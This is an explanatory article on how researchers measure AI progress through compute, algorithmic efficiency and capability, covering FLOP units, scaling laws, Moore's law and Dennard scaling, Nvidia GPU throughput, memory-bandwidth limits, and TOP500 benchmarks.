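# Measuring compute and algorithmic progress in AI systems

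## Hardware, software and capability as three things to measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve partly because developers run them on more and faster hardware, and partly because better software and data get more out of each calculation. Researchers try to measure each of these contributions and what the finished systems can do. Forecasters use these measurements to project how capable later systems will be and how much they will cost to build.

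Money buys chips, which perform arithmetic. Training uses that arithmetic and data to produce a model, which performs tasks either by itself or as part of a larger program that lets it act.

### From money to arithmetic

The computing for one training run of a leading model cost about 500 million US dollars by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Computing is the largest item in a developer's budget. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) broke down the development cost of four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Much of what the staff produce is software, in the form of better training methods and cleaner data. Total spending therefore does not show whether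 a bigger budget went to more hardware, better software or both.

The chips work on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers that may have a fractional part. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The plural, FLOPs, refers to a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. Multiplying the rate by time gives the total. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak throughput (the highest rate it could reach with every arithmetic unit always busy) of 989 trillion FLOP/s in one common number format. An hour at that rate comes to $3.56 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, according to the online guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*.

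People mix up the two units often, and the results can be badly wrong. The discussion under a forum post titled *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* preserves a good specimen. Someone in a chat group had written that the human brain uses about $10^{16}$ "flops" and that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ "flops". The writer concluded that GPT-3 had used ten million times more than the brain, and wondered why human-level AI had not arrived. But the brain figure is a rate (and a very rough estimate), while the GPT-3 figure is a total. Dividing one by the other gives a time:

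$$\frac{10^{23}\ \text{FLOPs}}{10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

On these numbers, training GPT-3 took as much arithmetic as one brain does in ten million seconds, or about four months.

Some units are easy to misread in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported its training runs in "PF-days". A PF-day is a total, although its name starts with a rate. It is the number of operations that a machine running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs in a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs.

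Bengio and colleagues note that people use "compute" to mean chips, their speed, or computing resources in general. Training compute and inference compute are more precise terms. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the model afterwards, when someone gives it a question or task.

### From arithmetic to a model

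A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of connected simple calculations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are "weights", which set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training sets the parameters by starting from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction slightly improves the model's output on the training examples.

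A language model's training examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is trained mainly to predict the next token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Because every token passes through the network's parameters, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text kept out of training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

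Training compute and inference compute trade off. A small model takes less compute to run, because each token it reads or writes passes through fewer parameters, but it needs more training text to reach the same loss as a big one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, when around 20 would have made the best use of the training compute. Its developers used the extra training compute to get a model that takes little compute to run, so a comparison of training compute alone would make it look wasteful.

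### The scaling law

Bigger training runs lower the loss, and they do so along a surprisingly smooth curve. Researchers call the pattern a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives it in a simple form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with compute $C$. The floor $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because no one can always predict the next word of a text. Researchers find the positive constants $A$ and $\alpha$ by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Because compute is raised to a negative power, multiplying it by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. This excess loss falls along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

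The exponent $\alpha$ is small, so reducing the loss substantially takes far more compute. In their systematic study of language models, Kaplan and colleagues fitted their data without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, provided the developer chooses a sensible model size for the compute budget. Doubling the compute then multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.05}$, or 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

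Kaplan and colleagues noted that this line cannot continue indefinitely, because the loss has to level off before it reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a curve with a floor at a loss of about 1.69. Their constants imply that the loss above the floor shrinks with an exponent of about 0.15, so halving it takes roughly ninety times the compute. The earlier figure of a million times was for halving the whole loss, so an exponent means little without the formula it came from. The exponent also depends on the data, and applying a scaling law beyond the range of the runs it was fitted to is extrapolation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that these "laws" lack the long record of precise experiment behind the laws of physics, and that their exponents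 need not be universal.

Even so, every common measure of software progress starts from this curve. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains the idea in a 2026 essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With a better training method, a developer can reach the same performance with less compute, so the whole curve moves to the left. The factor by which the required compute falls measures how much the software improved. Multiplying the compute used by this factor gives effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. One can also measure the shift vertically, as higher performance for the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways.

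The horizontal reading is sensitive to small changes in loss because the curve is so flat. With Kaplan's exponent, a new method that lowers the loss by 3.4% counts as a doubling of compute, and a 1% error in the measured loss causes an error of about 22% in the compute saved.

Hoffmann and colleagues also produced a clear case of software progress. DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their fitted curves implied that Gopher was far too large for so little text, so they spent the same compute budget training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. It also needed less compute to run. The gain came from using the same training compute more effectively,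 not from more hardware. It is harder to say whether to call the improvement a better algorithm or more data, because Chinchilla's recipe was to use more data and fewer parameters.

### From a model to tasks

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is rarely what users want from it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. To find out what a model is good for, researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, such as a few hundred science questions or a collection of bugs to fix in real software.

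Capability tests often evaluate an agent rather than a model alone. In an agent, a model takes many steps with tools to finish a task. It might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The model cannot do any of this without a scaffold, the ordinary code that passes it instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. Van Duijn and colleagues, who call the scaffold a "harness", define such an agent as the model plus the harness. An agent's score therefore reflects both parts, and a better scaffold can raise it without any change to the model's parameters.

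More inference compute can also improve a model's performance. Bengio and colleagues report that language models got abruptly better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Developers extend this approach by training "reasoning" models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Users can then partly choose how much computation goes into an answer, so the same model can have several scores on the same test.

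Ability also rises unevenly across subjects. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering tests alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

### Why forecasters want separate answers

The chain raises three questions: how much computing the developer did, how much each operation achieved, and what the resulting system can do.

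Training compute and capability can move in opposite directions, so someone who tracks only compute can mistake progress for decline. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Bengio and colleagues, but GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks.

Software progress is the hardest of the three to measure because researchers have to infer it. They estimate how much computing was used and how capable the resulting systems are, then attribute to software whatever improvement the computing does not explain. This remainder also includes errors in either estimate and the effects of anything else that changed over the same period. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" comes from better training data, and that compute, algorithms and data should be treated separately. Millidge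 bases this claim on experience, without detailed evidence, but whether or not it is correct, the remainder alone does not identify its causes.

Despite these difficulties, forecasters measure hardware and software separately because the two face different limits. Compute depends on investment, chip factories and electricity, any of which could run short. Bengio and colleagues reason that if investors lost patience, further gains would have to come more from algorithms. Ho adds that when software improves quickly, the compute needed for a given ability shrinks, so an ability that only the richest laboratories can afford today comes within reach of many others, including people who would misuse it. Forecasters who tracked only the number of chips at the leading laboratories would miss this spread.

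How much the split matters to a forecast depends on whether software can improve without more hardware. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) write capability as $Y = F(A \times C)$, where $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the multiplier that software contributes. They measure $Y$ by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. They assume that researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and that the supply of compute for experiments limits their progress. A slowdown in compute therefore slows capability through both smaller training runs and fewer discoveries. In their model, if the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. Applying the model to OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025 moved the date at which agents would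 complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on that assumption, which rules out by construction a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that hardware limits software progress so strongly. Its experiments separated improvements that help only in large training runs from those that also help in small ones. Because the second kind exists, the study concluded that restrictions on hardware could slow progress without stopping it. Both positions accept that scarce chips would slow software progress, but they differ over how much. Settling the matter requires a measurement of software progress that does not already include the effects of hardware.

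## Transistor counts and Moore's law

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Chipmakers form billions of these switches on a flat piece of silicon, the die, and wire them into circuits that store numbers or do arithmetic. A transistor count is the number of switches on a chip. It measures how much circuitry the chip has, regardless of what that circuitry does. In most modern processors, more than half of the transistors store data rather than do arithmetic.

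### Moore's two forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one. Components included resistors and diodes as well as transistors. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. Moore expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

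That is roughly a doubling every year for ten years. Moore drew the line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the roughly 65,000-fold growth in chip complexity since 1959 by source. Larger dies accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly wasting less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components. Moore thought this last source could supply at most another factor of four, and so forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s. Larger dies and finer lines alone had produced a doubling about every 21 months, which is close to the forecast rate.

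Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, while his 1975 curve followed the most complex chips on sale. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from a separate forecast about performance by David House of Intel.

### Four claims with one name

Moore said in 1995 that "Moore's law" had come to refer to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. At least four of these trends matter for AI hardware, and by the mid-2020s they had diverged.

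Intel's *Press Kit* describes Moore's law as a doubling of transistors per chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Whether this still holds depends on whether "chip" means a die or a package. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 AI processor, has 54 billion transistors on one die. The B200, from 2024, has 208 billion across two dies in one package. Between the two processors, the number of transistors per package doubled about every two years, while the number per die took about four years to double.

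**Transistors per area.** *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), by two Nvidia engineers, lists die sizes and transistor counts for four generations of chips. Dividing count by area gives about 26 million transistors per square millimetre for the V100 (2017), 66 million for the A100, 98 million for the H100 (2022) and at most 130 million for the B200. Annual growth in density therefore fell from about 36% to 22%, and then to no more than 15%. Doubling every two years requires 41%. These figures somewhat understate what the best factories could do, because the H100 and B200 were made on two variants of the same process. At the end of 2023, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, put the industry's doubling time at closer to three years. Density was still rising in 2025 and 2026, but more slowly than Moore forecast in 1975.

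**Cost per transistor** was Moore's original subject, but it has the least evidence today because chipmakers publish their transistor counts and rarely their costs. Doubling the density doesn't lower the cost per transistor if the processed silicon costs twice as much, and each generation of factories has cost more than the last. The price of the most advanced lithography tools, which print the circuit patterns, doubles about every four years. Economists found that computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell 23% a year in the late 1990s but only 2% a year in 2010–2013. So in 2026 it is unsafe to assume that smaller transistors are also much cheaper.

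Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys on AI chips doubled every 2.1 years, and some forecasters still project about that pace. This growth can continue even when the cost per transistor stops falling, because designers can get more arithmetic out of the same number of transistors.

In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Moore's law was dead, and a few days later Gelsinger said it was alive. Whether they disagreed depends on which claim each of them meant by "Moore's law".

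### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years people could treat all these claims as one, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard of IBM set out the reasons with colleagues in 1974. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30%, to 0.7 of what it was:

1. Its area falls to $0.7^2$, or about half, so twice as many fit in the same space.
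2. Its capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch it, falls to 0.7.
3. The engineers lower the voltage to 0.7 as well. The insulator under the gate is now thinner, so the electric field across it stays the same.
4. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock, the signal that sets the pace of the whole chip, can run about 1.4 times faster.

The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance $C$, the square of the voltage $V$ and the clock frequency $f$:

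$$P \propto C\,V^2 f \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.7 \times 0.7^2 \times \frac{1}{0.7} = 0.49$$

Each transistor uses half the power and there are twice as many, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Each generation therefore had twice the transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and needed no extra cooling. Moore had noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit allows higher speed at the same power per area.

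Real chips followed these rules only loosely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recount in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that the industry kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, then lowered it roughly in step with transistor dimensions. Designers also doubled clock frequencies with each generation, although the rules allowed only a 1.4-fold increase. Power density in microprocessors rose about thirtyfold.

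Leakage current limited how far engineers could lower transistor voltages. A transistor turns on when its gate passes a threshold voltage, but some current flows even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, report that at high operating temperature, leakage rises tenfold for each reduction of about 100 millivolts in the threshold. Better manufacturing cannot remove this exponential growth, because its steepness depends on temperature. Engineers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold. They also had to keep the supply voltage well above it, because a transistor switches slowly when the two are close. By the 90-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s, the supply voltage had reached 1 to 1.2 volts, and Dennard and colleagues calculated that lowering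 both voltages further would raise the total power needed for the same performance.

With the voltage fixed, step 3 no longer applies, and the same formula gives $0.7 \times 1 \times 1/0.7 = 1$. Each smaller transistor therefore uses as much power as the larger one did. Twice as many fit in the same area, so that area produces twice the heat after one generation and four times as much after two.

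Designers gave up on faster clocks instead. Intel cancelled two processors in 2004 because of the heat, and clock speeds have barely risen since about 2005. The performance of a single processor core, the part of a chip that works through one sequence of instructions, grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 but by 7% a year from 2011 to 2018. Transistor counts kept climbing throughout. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted as transistors were added. But after the scaling ended, makers could still add transistors if they supplied more power and cooling or ran the transistors less hard.

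Chip designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units at half speed deliver as much as one at full speed and use less energy, but only if the task splits into enough independent pieces. Dennard and colleagues projected that two further generations could put four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each about 32% faster. Under the old rules, each would have been twice as fast. Horowitz and colleagues also point to circuits specialised for one kind of work, which avoid much of the overhead of general-purpose ones. Neural networks suit both methods because most of their arithmetic is multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), which splits into many independent multiplications and additions.

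### Three Nvidia chips compared

The A100, H100 and B200 are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that NVIDIA first sold for drawing images and that do thousands of calculations in parallel. An NVIDIA data sheet rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. According to NVIDIA (2024), starred ratings assume "sparsity", meaning that the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The dense rating, which counts only the arithmetic the chip performs, is half as high. Exxact's *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs* also uses the sparse rating for the A100, listing 624 TFLOP/s rather than 312 dense, while Lenovo Press gives both ratings for the B200, 2,250 TFLOP/s dense and 4,500 sparse. Comparing the A100's dense rating with the H100's starred one would show a sixfold gain, twice the true figure.

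The table combines these dense ratings with transistor counts and die areas from Tirumala and Wong, and power limits from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, billions | 54 | 80 | 208 (two dies of 104) |
| Die area, mm² | 826 | 814 | over 1,600 |
| Peak dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
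| Maximum power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Peak FLOP/s per transistor | 5,800 | 12,400 | 10,800 |

From the A100 to the H100, transistors rose 1.5-fold and throughput 3.2-fold. Most of the difference comes from the tensor cores, units that do nothing except multiply small blocks of a matrix and add up the results. The notes titled *H100 white paper* give 432 of them for the A100 and 528 for the H100. Each one does twice as much per clock cycle in the newer chip, and a faster clock adds about 30%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. Multiplied together, these account for the whole gain:

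$$\frac{528}{432} \times 2 \times 1.3 \approx 3.2$$

Nvidia could double the arithmetic in the tensor cores without doubling the memory, control circuits and connections around them, so the gain required relatively few additional transistors. It did require more power, and the power limit rose by 75%.

From the H100 to the B200, the order reversed, with transistors rising 2.6-fold and throughput 2.3-fold. The H100's die was already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so Nvidia built the B200 from two dies of about that size, joined by a very fast link. Moore had suggested in 1965 that building large systems from separately packaged parts might be cheaper, and the B200 applies a similar idea inside one package. The second die roughly doubled both transistor count and throughput. Per die, transistors rose by 30% and throughput by only 14%.

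A faster clock contributed little this time. Tirumala and Wong report that each of the chip's repeated processing blocks does twice as much dense 16-bit arithmetic per cycle as before, which leaves a factor of only 1.14 for additional blocks and a faster clock combined. Power is a likely reason, because the chip's 1,000 watts are split across two dies, giving each 500 watts, compared with 700 for the H100's single die.

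Nvidia does not publish how it divided the new transistors, but its engineers list several additions that do not speed up 16-bit arithmetic, including a data decompression unit, self-test circuits, and faster links to other chips. The tensor cores also gained 4-bit arithmetic. With each chip in its fastest format, 8-bit for the H100 and 4-bit for the B200, throughput rose about 4.5-fold, again much more than the transistor count.

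### What a transistor count still measures

Transistor count divided by die area remains a good measure of manufacturing. It rises as factories print finer patterns, whereas process names such as "4 nm" and "3 nm" no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip. The raw count is less informative because a maker can double it by packaging two dies together without improving the transistors.

A chip's transistor count is a poor measure of the work the chip can do. The H100, with 80 billion transistors, delivers 67 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic on its general-purpose units and 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores, about fifteen times as much. The count is an even poorer guide to how well a model trained on the chip will perform, since Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same training compute. An estimate of how much computing a developer did has to start with the chip's throughput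 in a stated number format and the share of that throughput the developer achieved.

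## Floating-point throughput: advertised and achieved

Chipmakers work out a chip's peak throughput from its design, without running anything on it. They multiply the number of arithmetic units by the operations each unit completes per tick of the clock, and then by the number of ticks per second. The H100 has 528 tensor cores. On 16-bit numbers, each core completes 512 multiply-adds per tick, and a multiply-add (multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total) counts as two operations. At 1.83 gigahertz, or 1.83 billion ticks per second, the calculation is

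$$528 \times 1{,}024 \times 1.83\times10^{9} \approx 9.89\times10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

or 989 TFLOP/s, the chip's dense 16-bit rating.

Each of the three factors can be given more than one value. The name "H100" covers several products, and NVIDIA (2022) lists 528 tensor cores for one version and 456 for another. Some people count a multiply-add as one operation rather than two, which *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* identifies as the most common reason that papers disagree by a factor of two. Clock speed also varies, because a chip slows down when it reaches its power limit. The A100 can run at 1,410 megahertz. To state the peak of A100 supercomputers, Nvidia used 1,305 megahertz, a speed the chip could hold through a long test, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise used the base speed of 1,095. The same measured performance is a 29% larger share of peak at 1,095 megahertz than at 1,410.

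### Number formats and sparsity

The H100's ratings differ by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on the number format and on which circuits do the arithmetic. The ratings in the table come from NVIDIA's published specifications for the fastest version. The dense figures in the last three rows are half the published ones, which assume sparsity.

| Format and circuits | Dense TFLOP/s | TFLOP/s with sparsity |
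|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general-purpose units | 34 | – |
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 | – |
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 67 | – |
| TF32 (19 bits), tensor cores | 495 | 989 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The figure 989 appears twice, once for 16-bit arithmetic and once for TF32 with half the multiplications skipped, so readers need to know the number format and whether multiplications are skipped to interpret a rating.

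A floating-point number is written in binary scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold the exponent, which sets how large or small the number can be, and the rest hold the mantissa, its significant digits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7, which gives it a much wider range but somewhat less precision. The H100 also has two 8-bit formats, E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, with 5 and 2. The usual 4-bit format has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit.

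Each lost mantissa bit doubles the gap between neighbouring numbers. Both 16-bit formats store π as 3.140625, while E4M3 stores it as 3.25, and E5M2 and the 4-bit format store it as 3. The largest number also shrinks, from 65,504 in FP16 to 448 in E4M3 and 6 in the 4-bit format. Nvidia's version of the 4-bit format, NVFP4, therefore stores an extra scale factor for every sixteen numbers.

Trained models often tolerate this rounding, but training is more sensitive to it because it consists of many small adjustments. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.008, so if training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the sum rounds back to 1. Developers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the weights and use the narrow formats only for the multiplications. The H100's tensor cores multiply 8-bit numbers but can add the products in 16 or 32 bits. A training run has no single peak rate if it switches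 between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic from one layer to the next, as NVIDIA says its software does.

Lower-precision arithmetic lets a chip use smaller multipliers and move fewer bytes. Epoch AI found that AI chips released up to 2023 were on average about 8 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic as in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast in 8-bit integer arithmetic. Some of this gain comes from the tensor cores rather than the narrower numbers. 32-bit performance would take about seven years to improve eightfold at the pace Epoch AI found. But designers can't keep halving the width of numbers, because two halvings take a 4-bit number down to a single bit.

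The H100's sparse ratings are double the dense ones because they also count the multiplications that the chip skips. They apply only when two weights in every group of four neighbours are zero, and other models run at the dense rate. To benefit, a developer has to force half of the weights to zero and make sure that the model still works.

Halving a sparse rating does not always give the dense one. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 data-centre GPU, has a headline rating of 50 petaFLOP/s (50,000 TFLOP/s) for sparse 4-bit arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. The news site Dataconomy puts the dense figure at 35 petaFLOP/s, so the sparse rating is 1.4 times the dense one. Rubin's dense 4-bit rate is more than 1,000 times the rate of its 64-bit circuits.

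That gap is so wide that Nvidia now uses the low-precision circuits for high-precision work. Nvidia says its software splits each 32-bit or 64-bit input into several narrower pieces, multiplies them on the tensor cores, and combines the products into one precise result. On Rubin this gives about 200 TFLOP/s of 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 33 from the 64-bit circuits. The 200 counts finished 64-bit results, each of which takes many smaller operations, so here the advertised figure is far below the arithmetic the chip performs. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, has questioned the method's accuracy. Dataconomy reports that AMD considers it good for well-conditioned problems, where a small error in the input causes only a small error in the answer.

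### The memory limit

Arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have reached them, and a large model's weights sit in memory chips beside the processor. The H100 reads from this memory at up to 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). The roofline model, a standard tool for analysing program speed, combines this limit with peak throughput:

$$R = \min(P,\ B \times I)$$

$R$ is the highest rate a program can attain, $P$ is peak throughput, and $B$ is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip moves data to and from memory. $I$ is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte moved. On a graph, $R$ rises with $I$ and then goes flat at $P$, which gives the model its name. For dense 16-bit arithmetic on the H100, the bend comes at 989 / 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. Below that intensity, more arithmetic units would not make the program faster.

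A language model writing a reply does far too few operations per byte to reach peak throughput. It produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights for each token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte. At that intensity, an H100 can attain 3.35 TFLOP/s, or a third of one percent of its peak. LLaMA-3 8B has 8 billion parameters, so its weights take up 16 gigabytes (GB). The arithmetic for each token would take only 16 microseconds at peak throughput, but the H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights, so it can generate at most about 210 tokens per second.

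Operators recover much of the lost throughput by batching, which means answering many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token, so a batch of 32 does 32 operations per byte. Counting only the weights, the limits for LLaMA-3 8B on one H100 are:

| Users in the batch | Attainable TFLOP/s | Share of peak | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
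|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.3% | 210 | 210 |
| 32 | 107 | 11% | 210 | 6,700 |
| 295 | 989 | 100% | 210 | 62,000 |
| 590 | 989 | 100% | 105 | 62,000 |

With up to 295 users, adding another barely slows the replies. Beyond that, the users share a fixed arithmetic throughput, so each additional user slows everyone's reply.

In practice the gain is smaller, because the chip also stores intermediate results for every earlier token of each conversation and rereads them for each new token. Users cannot share these results, which take up about a gigabyte for an 8,000-token conversation with LLaMA-3 8B. With 32 such conversations, the chip reads about 50 GB per step instead of 16 GB, and the limit on total output falls from 6,700 tokens per second to about 2,200. Around 60 such conversations would fill the H100's 80 GB of memory, so a batch of 295 is impossible at that length.

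Narrower weights help even when arithmetic isn't the bottleneck. With 8-bit weights the chip reads half as many bytes per token, so a single user's limit doubles to about 420 tokens per second.

Other parts of the work come much closer to peak. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens acts like a batch of 1,000. Training also processes many tokens at once, and most of its arithmetic is in large matrix multiplications. Multiplying two square matrices with $n$ rows takes $2n^3$ operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip must move at least $6n^2$ bytes to read both matrices and write the result. The intensity is therefore $n/3$ operations per byte, which passes 295 when $n$ is about 900. The matrices in large models are bigger than that. But training also includes steps such as adding two lists of numbers, which does only one operation for every six bytes.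 These steps take up a good deal of the running time even though they account for few of the operations.

Memory has long improved more slowly than arithmetic, a problem engineers call the memory wall. In Epoch AI's data up to 2023, the memory bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every four years and their arithmetic throughput every 2.3 years. Bandwidth has grown faster than that in Nvidia's newest chips. Rubin's is 22 TB/s, nearly seven times that of the H100 of four years earlier. Arithmetic throughput still grew more, rising almost eighteenfold when comparing each chip's fastest dense format. An operator would need a batch of about 400 to keep Rubin's 4-bit units busy, again counting only the memory traffic for the weights.

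The roofline is itself an upper limit. It assumes that the chip moves data and calculates at the same time without delays, and this simple form leaves out the links between chips. Finding a system's actual speed requires running it.

### Measured speed

Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 list of supercomputers, measures how quickly a machine solves a dense system of linear equations to 64-bit accuracy. A formula fixes the number of operations at about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ for $n$ equations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. The operator chooses $n$ and usually makes it as large as memory allows, because larger problems have higher arithmetic intensity.

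The test therefore makes the hardware look better than many other workloads would. China's LineShine, which took first place in June 2026, scored 2.198 exaFLOP/s ($2.198 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second), or 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It also ranks first on a companion test, HPCG, but reaches less than 1% of its peak there. HPCG uses equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so the machine performs only a few operations on each number it fetches from memory. A third test, HPL-MxP, lets the machine do most of the calculation in low precision and then refine the answer. All scores in the table are in exaFLOP/s.

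| Machine | Linpack | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 0.0220 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 0.0174 | 16.7 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 0.0141 | 11.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 0.0056 | 11.6 |

LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan on Linpack but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP. TOP500 attributes LineShine's modest gain from low precision to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. News coverage focuses on the Linpack ranking, but the last column is more relevant to AI.

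Comparing these scores with the speeds of AI clusters can easily mislead. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a 16-bit peak of 99 exaFLOP/s, which looks like 45 times LineShine's score, but its 64-bit peak is 6.7 exaFLOP/s, about two and a half times LineShine's 64-bit peak of 2.736. The TOP500 is also an unreliable count of AI hardware, since owners decide whether to enter their machines. The November 2026 edition had only 27 new systems, the fewest in the list's history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low number to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

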